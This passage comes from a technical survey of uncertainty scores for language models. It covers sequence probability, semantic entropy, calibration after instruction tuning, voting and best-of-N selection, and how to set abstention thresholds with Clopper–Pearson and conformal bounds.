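Neither sequence probability nor semantic entropy improved steadily with model size. Their ranking depended mainly on the dataset. At every size, semantic entropy did better on Natural Questions and sequence probability did better on TriviaQA. The G-NLL experiment had a similar split between TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which draws on the same search queries as Natural Questions.

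P(True) is the exception, since its rank relative to semantic entropy did change with model size. On TriviaQA, it was far behind semantic entropy at 3 billion parameters and ahead of it at 14 billion. Model family matters at least as much as size. On the same dataset, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.533 for Llama 2 7B and 0.640 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.832 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

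Cao and colleagues also proposed a score that, like sequence probability, needs only one output. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", then multiplies these sums across the answer. The score improved on plain sequence probability by 0.011 to 0.057 across all three model sizes and all three datasets.

The broadest evidence that size helps comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro and compared length-normalised probability with two kinds of stated confidence: a number the model gives, and hedging words such as "probably", which another model converts to a score. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally had lower calibration error and higher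 AUROC. The gains levelled off, and the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with larger ones. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models were often close to guessing.

The score based on hedging words partly reversed the trend, with a higher AUROC for some of the smaller models. Tao and colleagues traced this to small models that ignored the instructions or gave no sign of confidence. The judging model rated these responses as uncertain, and many were wrong. The score was detecting failures to follow instructions, which become rarer as models improve.

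The difficulty of the questions may explain why size helped on MMLU-Pro but not on trivia. A model with 3 billion parameters already answers many trivia questions correctly, and its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On MMLU-Pro, the smallest models may be answering nearly at random, which would leave little difference between right and wrong answers for a score to detect. This explanation fits the results for Hossen and colleagues' small models, whose confidence was close to useless on a related test.

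### Models under 4 billion parameters

In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) claims that token entropy gives no useful signal in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Mudgal had models of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters answer questions from five benchmarks, with larger models of up to 4 billion available as a fallback. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers in 32 of the 35 combinations of model pair and dataset.

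Semantic entropy from five samples varied more. Mudgal used it to decide which questions to pass to the larger model. This raised average accuracy across the datasets by 3 to 26 percentage points for six of the seven model pairs. The seventh pair, with Gemma 3 1B as the small model, lost 3 points. Gemma repeatedly gave the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy was also near zero.

The experiment is too weak to support such a general claim. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and the study reports no AUROC. It also doesn't compare the routing with sending the same number of randomly chosen questions to the better model, so much of the gain may come from using that model. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0% on WinoGrande under every method, although guessing between the two options would give 50%, which suggests a fault in how the software read the answers.

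The entropy figures also conflict with the samples. In one example, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, as the study reports for such tokens, all five samples would be D more than 99% of the time. The entropy and the samples must therefore refer to different distributions or different tokens.

Other tests found useful token probabilities in small models, including Qwen2.5 3B on TriviaQA and Hossen and colleagues' models on topic classification.

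### Instruction tuning and the order of the scores

In the G-NLL experiment, instruction tuning affected the choice between sequence probability and entropy more than model size did. The table gives AUROCs computed from the judge's labels and averaged over TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open. DSE is discrete semantic entropy.

| Model | Short phrases, G-NLL | Short phrases, DSE | Sentences, G-NLL | Sentences, DSE |
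|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.726 | 0.719 | 0.649 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.722 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.649 | 0.571 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.562 | 0.600 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, base | 0.728 | 0.716 | 0.612 | 0.624 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.629 |

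On short phrases, G-NLL matched or beat discrete semantic entropy for all six models. On full sentences from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it led by 0.078 for the base model but trailed by 0.038 for the instruction-tuned one. The ranking reversed on all three datasets. On TriviaQA, for example, G-NLL scored 0.692 against semantic entropy's 0.563 before instruction tuning, and 0.543 against 0.564 after it.

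When Aichberger and colleagues replaced the greedy answers with answers from a five-beam search, the same reversal appeared for sentences from both sizes of Llama. For the 8-billion-parameter model, G-NLL scored 0.591 against 0.578 before instruction tuning and 0.559 against 0.586 after it. Falcon Mamba showed no reversal, because discrete semantic entropy was slightly better on its sentences both before and after tuning.

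The experiment does not identify the cause. Instruction-tuned models may write more elaborate sentences, so that more of the NLL comes from the wording and less from the fact being stated. Discrete semantic entropy ignores wording, so its performance would drop less. Most applications use instruction-tuned models, so G-NLL's large lead on sentences from base models is a poor guide to its performance in practice. Its results on short phrases carry over to instruction-tuned models much better.

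### Calibration before and after post-training

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are often well calibrated. It measures confidence by sampling several answers at temperature 1, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of answers in the largest group. For the question about Australia's capital, the model's confidence would be 0.60, the total for Canberra.

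Suppose a base model is 70% confident in its answers to many questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its average loss on text like its training data. If the change is easy to learn, training should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is available. They assume that training finds such improvements, and they have partial theoretical support for that assumption.

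The change is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. This is plausible for a one-word or one-sentence answer, but much less so when the answer depends on a chain of reasoning that the model has yet to write. Post-training removes the other condition, since it often optimises something other than the probability of text, such as human approval.

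In experiments on four datasets, base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned before answering were not. A small model can therefore be well calibrated, although its confidence will often be low because it is often wrong.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased expected calibration error by 13.1%, apparently in percentage points. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, raised the error by another 2.7%. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own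 than in the same answer presented as the user's. The paper attributes poor calibration partly to benchmarks that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which makes guessing the better strategy.

Training on example responses may also cause overconfidence, not just reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, after models had trained on example responses. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others during training, reduced the calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy.

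Post-training can also make a score depend more on how the user phrases the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Differences between paraphrases consistently accounted for a larger share of the total variance in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Pooling answers across paraphrases barely improved the base model's calibration, which was already good on each wording.

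Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about post-training. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than base models at all sizes, for length-normalised probability and the two kinds of stated confidence. Some of the disagreement probably comes from their probability score, which averages over the whole response, including a short chain of reasoning. That average need not equal the chance that the answer is right. If most responses average about 0.9 per token, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy will look better calibrated even if its probabilities stay the same. Their prompt also required a fixed format, which base models are worse at following, and they excluded responses that broke it.

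Studies also conflict on the effect of reasoning. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3's reasoning mode improved calibration substantially and ranking modestly, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning disrupted calibration in base models. Both results could be right, because Qwen3 had extensive post-training and the studies measured different quantities, agreement among sampled answers and average token probability.

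Poor calibration after post-training is no reason to reject sequence probability for ranking, since rescaling can correct it. On short phrases, G-NLL's AUROC against the judge's labels fell by only 0.004 to 0.024 after instruction tuning. But a threshold chosen for a base model may be badly wrong for the instruction-tuned version.

### Entropy in long texts

Calibration can also refer to a model's entropy over long texts, which requires no labels for right and wrong. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model calibrated if its average entropy per token on text it generates equals its average NLL per token on human-written text. They tested models from 0.41 to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming problems, with outputs of up to 1,024 tokens.

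The base models' entropy was too high, and it rose as the text went on. A model occasionally generates a rare token that it barely saw in training, and everything after that token becomes harder to predict. In a simplified version of this process, the chance of generating a token seen only once in training is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the number of training tokens and α describes how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely help. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is about −1/3.

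The measured exponents were similar, at around −0.05 for the two kinds of ordinary text and −0.3 for code. At those rates, making a model ten times as large reduces its error by about 11% on ordinary text and 50% on code. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster on text, with error falling by about 26% for the same increase in size.

Instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy, but it also makes the model worse at predicting text written by people. In the largest models, it lowered entropy too far. The size of this effect varied between model families.

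Cao, Valiant and Liang's results suggest caution with thresholds on mean token entropy in long outputs, because the same value can mean different things after 100 tokens and after 1,000. A larger base model does little to fix this for ordinary text. They did not test whether entropy predicts errors, so their results do not show which score works better.

### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Tao and colleagues included commercial models available in 2025 and found that high accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. GPT-4.1 was poorly calibrated, and Qwen3-235B-A22B was better calibrated despite being less accurate. Outside researchers cannot repeat the token-probability part of that test on GPT-6 Astra because it returns no log-probabilities.

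Even less is known about how learned selectors change with size. Tao and colleagues left them out, along with entropy over sampled answers. Stacey and colleagues tested probes on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters from different families, so their results cannot separate the effect of size from that of family. Larger size could help or hurt a probe. A larger model's hidden states may separate known answers from guesses more clearly, but they are also longer, with 5,120 entries in Qwen2.5 14B against 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a linear probe has more weights to fit from the same number of labels.

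## Choosing among several answers to one question

Most of the AUROCs so far compare answers to different questions. A program can also sample several answers to one question and use a score to choose among them. In best-of-N selection, it draws N answers and returns the one with the best score. In weighted voting, it adds up the scores of answers that agree and returns the answer with the largest total. A score that only tracks the difficulty of the question helps with neither method.

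Sequence probability depends on both the difficulty of the question and the wording of the answer, and *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) calls the influence of wording a major limitation. Suppose a model's answers have an average NLL of 5 nats on an easy question and 15 on a hard one. Differences in wording add variation with a standard deviation of about 2 nats, and right answers to either question average 0.5 nats lower than wrong ones. If the NLLs follow normal distributions, a right answer scores better than a wrong answer to the same question only 57% of the time. If we pool 100 answers to each question, with 90 right on the easy question and 20 on the hard one, 7,200 of the 9,900 right–wrong pairs compare a right answer to the easy question with a wrong answer to the hard one. The right answer nearly always scores better in those pairs, which raises the pooled AUROC to 0.87.

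Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on next-token probabilities, using five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. In every model, each score ranked questions by difficulty better than it ranked answers to one question. One score is the average log-probability of the most likely token at each step, which under greedy decoding equals the answer's mean log-probability. Among answers to one question, its AUROC was near or below 0.5 for two Qwen3 models and the larger of two Gemma 4 models. The smaller Gemma model did comparatively well on both rankings.

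### Sequence probability at four levels

Zenn and Geiping tested sequence probability itself, using eight decoding methods. Low-temperature sampling and three filters that remove unlikely tokens adjust the probabilities one token at a time. The other four methods work on whole sequences. Beam search and best-of-N search for the most probable sequence, while two versions of power sampling draw a sequence y with probability proportional to p(y | x)^α. With α above 1, this favours probable sequences without always choosing the most probable one.

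The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, in base and post-trained versions. They answered up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500, GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU, MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval and IFEval (following instructions, such as a required format).

Across questions, with the model, benchmark and decoding method fixed, more probable answers were generally correct more often. The correlation was strongest on MATH500. It was mostly positive for post-trained models, but base models had negative correlations on IFEval. The decoding method made little difference.

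These correlations can be high even when log-probability barely separates correct from incorrect answers. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten equal groups by log-probability and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. If accuracy rose in equal steps from 45% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest, the correlation could be close to 1, but the AUROC would be only about 0.54. They also did not include a length-only baseline, but averaging log-probability per token instead of summing it barely changed the rank correlations, which suggests that length does not fully explain them.

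The correlation across questions rose with accuracy (r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones, over all combinations of model, benchmark and method). Results from the same benchmark cluster together, so some other feature of the benchmarks may explain part of this trend. If accuracy is the cause, probability is least informative where a model makes the most mistakes.

Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between probability and correctness for each prompt. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. Some of the spread is noise, since correlations computed from 32 answers would vary by about 0.18 even if probability and correctness were unrelated. The averages near zero are stronger evidence of a weak relationship. Prompts that the model answered correctly more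 often tended to have more positive correlations, but the correlations for prompts with high and low accuracy overlapped heavily.

Each decoding method has a setting, such as the temperature or the number of answers in best-of-N. One extreme of the setting almost always produced more probable outputs than the other, but those outputs were less accurate about as often as they were more accurate. A developer therefore can't tune these settings by choosing the value that gives the highest probability.

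Zenn and Geiping compared other methods with low-temperature sampling. None reliably beat it across benchmarks, even though they chose each method's best setting after seeing the results. Power sampling reliably found more probable outputs, but these were not always more accurate. Methods that work token by token often produced less probable but more accurate outputs.

Much of the correlation across questions probably comes from differences in difficulty, and a decoding method can't make a question easier. That would explain why the correlation doesn't carry over to the other three levels.

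The experiment used models of up to about 8 billion parameters and limited outputs to 3,072 tokens, and the main results exclude Qwen3's thinking mode. When Zenn and Geiping turned that mode on, many responses hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Their results therefore provide little evidence about long reasoning in the leading models of 2026.

### Why a harder search can give a worse answer

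Researchers in machine translation encountered this problem earlier. Zenn and Geiping cite studies from 2017 and 2018 in which translations got worse as beam search kept more partial translations at each step. Other studies found that beam search produced repetitive text.

Length can explain some of this. A good 20-token translation whose token probabilities average 0.8 has a sequence probability of about 0.012. If the model gives a probability of 0.02 to ending the output immediately, an empty translation is more probable than the good one. Greedy decoding would never choose the end token there, but a wide enough search would return the empty translation.

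Dividing by length removes this preference for short outputs but can create a preference for long ones. The beam search in Zenn and Geiping's experiment used software that normalises by length, and the search produced very long outputs with low sequence probabilities that were often less accurate. Best-of-N is a cleaner test of whether choosing the most probable output helps.

A harder search can also fail when there are many ways to reach the right answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by six different chains of reasoning, each with a probability of 0.10, and a wrong answer by one chain with a probability of 0.40. A single random sample is right 60% of the time. Best-of-N by sequence probability returns the wrong answer whenever the 0.40 chain appears in the sample, so drawing more answers makes it worse:

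| Answers sampled | Accuracy of the most probable answer | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 9 | 1% | 73% |

### Plain and weighted votes

Majority voting, or self-consistency, extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one. An answer's share of the votes estimates its probability summed over all chains of reasoning that reach it.

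Weighting each vote by sequence probability distorts this estimate. Random sampling already makes probable responses appear more often, so weighting the votes counts probability twice. The expected total for an answer is proportional to the sum of p(y | x)² over the responses that lead to it. In the example, the right answer gets 6 × 0.10² = 0.06 and the wrong one gets 0.40² = 0.16, so the weighted vote tends to pick the wrong answer even though the plain vote tends to pick the right one.

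Zenn and Geiping compared probability-weighted voting with plain majority voting on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU, using the Qwen3 models. Under low-temperature sampling, weighted voting often did worse than a plain majority vote. They attribute this to the lack of a consistent correlation between probability and correctness among answers to the same question. With power sampling, the weights made no consistent difference. Plain votes over power samples mostly did better than ordinary voting on MATH500 but mostly did worse on GPQA and MMLU.

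Taubenfeld and colleagues got a small gain from probability weights by computing them differently. They weighted each response in proportion to exp(c/T), where c is its length-normalised probability and a smaller T makes differences in c matter more. Two responses with scores of 0.85 and 0.80 get nearly equal weights at T = 1, but at T = 0.05 the first counts 2.7 times as much. A very large T gives a plain majority vote, and a T near 0 gives best-of-N. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T for each model and type of score on a tenth of the questions.

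The table shows relative accuracy gains over majority voting with the same number of answers, averaged over nine models and four datasets. The last column shows how many answers majority voting needed to match a weighted vote over ten answers.

| Weight | Gain with 5 answers | Gain with 10 answers | Votes needed to match 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
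| Model rates its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Length-normalised probability | 1.1% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

At an accuracy of 70%, a relative gain of 0.8% means about six more correct answers per 1,000 questions. The reduction in samples is more useful, but part of it depends on tuning the weights. Ten answers weighted by length-normalised probability did as well as 14.6 answers under plain voting when the weights were tuned, and as well as 13.1 when they were not.

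The two studies also used different models and mostly different benchmarks, so the weighting formula may not be the only reason they disagree. A developer without labelled questions to tune T has little reason to prefer probability weights to a plain vote.

### Self-certainty and DeepConf

Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song proposed in 2025 for best-of-N selection, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens, its value at one step is

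self-certainty = −(1/V) Σᵥ ln(V × p(v))

The score for a response is the average over its tokens. *Compare to Correct* (2026) points out that self-certainty uses the whole distribution at each step, whereas perplexity uses only the probability of the token the model wrote.

The two can disagree about which step is more certain. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005 give a self-certainty of 1.61, even though the top two tokens are almost equally likely. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, one token is far more likely than the rest, but self-certainty is only 0.90. Very low probabilities for some tokens raise self-certainty, even when the remaining tokens are about equally likely.

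DeepConf, by Fu and colleagues, averages −ln p over the 20 most likely tokens at each step. It can then average these values over only part of the response, such as the end or the least confident stretch, so that a long confident passage does not hide an uncertain one.

Self-certainty can also weight votes. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) notes that votes weighted by raw scores are sensitive to the scale of the scores. One version of the method therefore weights each response by its rank among the candidates.

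Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested these scores on five reasoning models and compared them with a new one. Prefix consistency cuts a response off after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the rest again and checks whether the final answer is the same. The table gives AUROCs among answers to the same problem, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark:

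| Model | Self-certainty | DeepConf (end of response) | P(True) | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.606 | 0.651 | 0.549 | 0.681 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.540 | 0.611 | 0.607 | 0.724 |
| Nemotron 3 30B | 0.521 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.703 |
| Nemotron 2 9B | 0.545 | 0.607 | 0.672 | 0.612 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.357 | 0.383 | 0.460 | 0.720 |

Self-certainty averages 0.51 over the five models, about the same as guessing. For Ministral, both self-certainty and DeepConf give wrong answers better scores than right ones. Reversing the scores would help, but an operator would need labelled answers to know that. The main table leaves out sequence probability, so readers can't use it to tell whether self-certainty or DeepConf is an improvement over sequence probability.

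Prefix consistency works because the model reproduces right answers more often than wrong ones. On the science benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. For a question with two possible answers, Iwase and colleagues prove how this difference lowers the probability that the right answer needs to win the vote. At these rates, a vote weighted by prefix consistency would choose the right answer, given enough samples, if the model gave it a probability above about 25%, compared with 50% for a plain vote.

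Rewriting the last quarter of each response uses roughly a quarter more tokens, so Iwase and colleagues compared voting methods at equal token budgets instead of equal numbers of samples. In the median case, their method needed 4.6 times fewer tokens to match the best accuracy of majority voting.

Scores based on token probabilities may also measure fluency more than reasoning. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) used mean log-likelihood, entropy or self-certainty to pick one of ten responses. They recomputed the scores after shuffling the reasoning steps, hiding earlier steps from the model or replacing the model with a much smaller one, and report that selection accuracy changed little. However, the text and tables give different sizes for these changes, and any selection rule does well on questions where nearly all ten responses are right.

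A human evaluation by Taubenfeld and colleagues suggests that confidence scores reflect some features of the reasoning. Two reviewers who did not know the scores looked for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses. They found them in 67% of the responses with low confidence relative to the model's other answers, and in 33% of those with high relative confidence.

Which part of the response is scored also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than ordinary words, so a response with more formulas can look more certain whether or not it is right. Early tokens indicated how hard the question was, but information about whether a particular response was right was concentrated near the end.

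The method used two certainty scores. Certainty early in the response determined how many responses to generate, and certainty near the end weighted the votes. Accuracy was 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and the method used 82.4% fewer tokens. Nearly all the benefit came from using fewer tokens, and the accuracy gain from weighting varied between models.

### Trained verifiers and reward models

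A verifier or reward model is a learned selector that scores candidate answers. An outcome reward model scores the finished response, and a process reward model scores each step. Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, by minimising

−ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(s⁺ − s⁻)))]

where s⁺ is the score of the better response and s⁻ that of the worse one. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the model gains nothing by learning which questions are hard. A selector trained on single answers labelled right or wrong can still lower its loss that way.

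Verifiers suit tasks such as essay writing, where voting doesn't work because a program can't easily tell whether two answers agree. They may also help with agents, which act by calling software tools. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) warns that self-certainty gives high scores to fluent text whether or not the agent is making progress, and sometimes gives low scores to correct but rare tool calls. A verifier trained on labelled agent runs could learn to recognise such calls. The disadvantages are that someone has to label the training data and that another model has to run on every candidate.

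It is unclear how much better a verifier would do than sequence probability with the same number of samples. Zenn and Geiping tested no trained verifiers, and Iwase and colleagues did not include any in their main comparison.

### Answers from different models

The candidates can also come from several models. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and gives its answers probabilities around 0.95, while model B is right 80% of the time and gives its answers probabilities around 0.70. A program that returns the more probable answer will almost always choose A's, so its accuracy will be about 60%. This can happen even if each model's probabilities rank its own answers well.

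Models differ in this way because post-training can make one model more confident than another, and because a model that writes longer answers has lower sequence probabilities. Length normalisation adds another difference, because models split text into tokens differently. An answer with a sequence probability of 0.35 has a length-normalised probability of 0.35 if it is one token long and 0.59 if it is two tokens long.

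Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested how much this matters for models that answer questions about images. They compared 34 confidence scores, including sequence probability, on 20 datasets. Of their 24 sets of candidate answers, 20 combined answers from different models and four contained three answers from one model.

Two of the sets paired GLM-4.6V-Flash with a version of Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, where GLM by itself scored 62.5%. The two versions of P(True) differ in how they read the model's judgement of its own answer.

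| Selection rule | GLM and Qwen (instruct) | GLM and Qwen (thinking) |
|---|---|---|
| Always use Qwen | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Probability of the first token | 65.0% | 67.6% |
| P(True), "confidence" version | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| P(True), "search" version | 66.7% | 70.7% |

The search version beat both models in the second pair but did much worse than Qwen alone in the first. The confidence version had almost exactly Qwen's accuracy in the first pair and GLM's in the second, which suggests that within each pair it nearly always chose that model's answer.

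Smith and Ferrie conclude that uncalibrated scores from different models can be useful, since some combinations beat the best single model. But the largest gains came from choosing the best score for each dataset, set of models and prompt after seeing the results. On OCRVQA, which requires reading text in images, every score in their comparison with earlier methods did worse than the best single model, by 3% to 51% in relative terms.

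The recommended starting point is best-of-N from one strong model, which puts all the scores on the same scale. With three answers from Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode, selecting by the search version of P(True) scored 70.0% on MMMU, compared with 68.4% for the best of the three runs. Selecting by the probability of the first token scored 67.9%, so a shared scale does not make every score useful.

An operator who wants to combine models can put their scores on a common scale by using labelled answers to fit a separate recalibration regression for each model. Each regression turns a model's scores into estimated chances that its answers are right. In the example with models A and B, A's answers would then score about 0.60 and B's about 0.80, so the program would usually choose B's.

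## Setting a threshold for answering or abstaining

Once a program has chosen an answer, it still has to decide whether to show it. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low error rate at any particular threshold, so the operator has to set the threshold from labelled answers:

1. Fix the highest tolerable error rate among the answers shown, such as 5%, and the confidence required in that limit, such as 95%.
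2. Run the finished system on questions like those it will receive, then score every answer and label it right or wrong. These are the calibration data.
3. Choose a threshold using one part of the calibration data.
4. Use the other part to compute a statistical upper limit on the error rate at that threshold.
5. Test the whole system on fresh questions.
6. After launch, keep labelling a random sample of the answers shown.

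### How many labels a limit requires

Suppose the program accepts n answers at a fixed threshold and all of them are right. If the true error rate were 5%, this would happen with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59. An operator therefore needs 59 accepted answers without an error to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Claiming an error rate below 10% with the same confidence requires 29 error-free answers, and below 1% requires 299.

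If k of the n accepted answers are wrong, the upper limit b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from n, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same equation to set thresholds for image classifiers. For a limit of 5%, it gives:

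| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 336 | 3.0% |

Only accepted answers count. If the threshold lets through 20% of answers, 59 accepted answers require about 295 labelled questions.

A simpler formula, Hoeffding's bound, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. It is much looser and needs 600 accepted answers without an error to support a 5% limit. Dong and Shinnou (2026) compared the two bounds in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, using semantic entropy from ten samples per question. They tested seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and split each dataset into calibration and test halves 100 times.

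On TriviaQA, the models got 9 to 17% of all answers wrong. With a target error rate of 5%, Hoeffding's bound gave no acceptable threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The Clopper–Pearson bound gave one in every split for four models, which then answered 57 to 72% of the questions. For Vicuna 7B, it gave one in only 1 of 100 splits. With a 10% target, the Clopper–Pearson bound always gave a threshold, and the models answered between 52% and nearly all of the questions.

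A threshold is suspect if it passes on only a few splits. The one threshold that passed for Vicuna 7B had a test error rate of 5.7%. For Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, thresholds passed on 14 splits, and their test error averaged 5.5%. The statistical guarantee applies across all calibration sets, including those that yield no threshold. If most sets yield none, the few that do probably happened to contain unusually few errors.

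The limit also applies only to errors as labelled. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough, so their 5% limit applies to answers that were not similar enough. Random label errors usually make the threshold stricter, because most accepted answers are right and flipping their labels makes them look like errors. A correctness function that accepts wrong answers makes the threshold looser, and the limit then understates the true error rate.

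For long text, the sample size should be counted in texts rather than claims, because a model that confuses two people can get several claims in one biography wrong at once. So 59 correct claims from three biographies are weaker evidence than 59 correct answers to separate questions. Goren and colleagues calibrate their confidence threshold on whole prompts, using 30% of each benchmark, which is about 55 prompts for the biographies. Their algorithm aims to keep the share of unsupported claims from exceeding the target by more than a small tolerance.

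### The cost of trying many thresholds

The figure of 59 holds only if the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the labels used for the limit. A program that tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes has 100 chances to pass one by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each test uses δ = 0.0005, and a limit of 5% requires 149 accepted answers without an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search that tests only about ten thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples, so they need 104. Splitting the labels, as in steps 3 and 4, leaves one threshold to test, so 59 is enough again.

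Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the divided δ but use the full δ in their experiments. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and needs no correction if it stops at the first failure. Their published algorithm continues after failures and keeps the largest threshold that passes, so this justification doesn't apply.

### What conformal methods guarantee

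Conformal methods use labelled examples to give a guarantee about the next one, whatever the quality of the model or the score. They assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to arrive in any order. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, describes a standard version that picks the most permissive setting for which

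(total loss on n calibration examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next example. The method requires a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens. One such loss equals 1 when the program shows a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the program may show at most 49 wrong answers. This 5% limit applies to all questions, including those the program doesn't answer, so if it answered only 200 of the 999, about a quarter of the answers shown could be wrong.

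The error rate among answers shown falls when the program accepts one more right answer and rises when it accepts one more wrong one, so the standard guarantee does not apply to it. Angelopoulos proves a weaker bound for this case, which adds

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

to the target. K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one answer is left out. With α = 0.05, 999 calibration questions and an average K of 5, the addition is about 1 percentage point.

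*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that this addition has to be divided by the share of questions answered. For a program that answers 20% of questions, the guarantee is then only 9.75%, not the 5% target. The paper also gives an example where the largest threshold that looks safe on the calibration data misses the target, even though all the questions come from the same source.

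Their remedy is to start from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and search only slightly beyond it. For example, if the model answers half of all questions at that threshold with a 4% error rate, and the target is 10%, one of their formulas limits the search to 33 more answers on a set of 1,000 calibration questions, or about 3 percentage points of extra coverage.

Conformal guarantees of this kind hold on average over possible calibration sets. An average error rate of 5% allows some sets to produce a threshold with 3% errors and others one with 8%. With the Clopper–Pearson procedure, at least 95% of calibration sets produce either a threshold whose error rate is within the limit or no threshold. An operator who sets one threshold and keeps it usually needs this second kind of guarantee.

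### When the questions change

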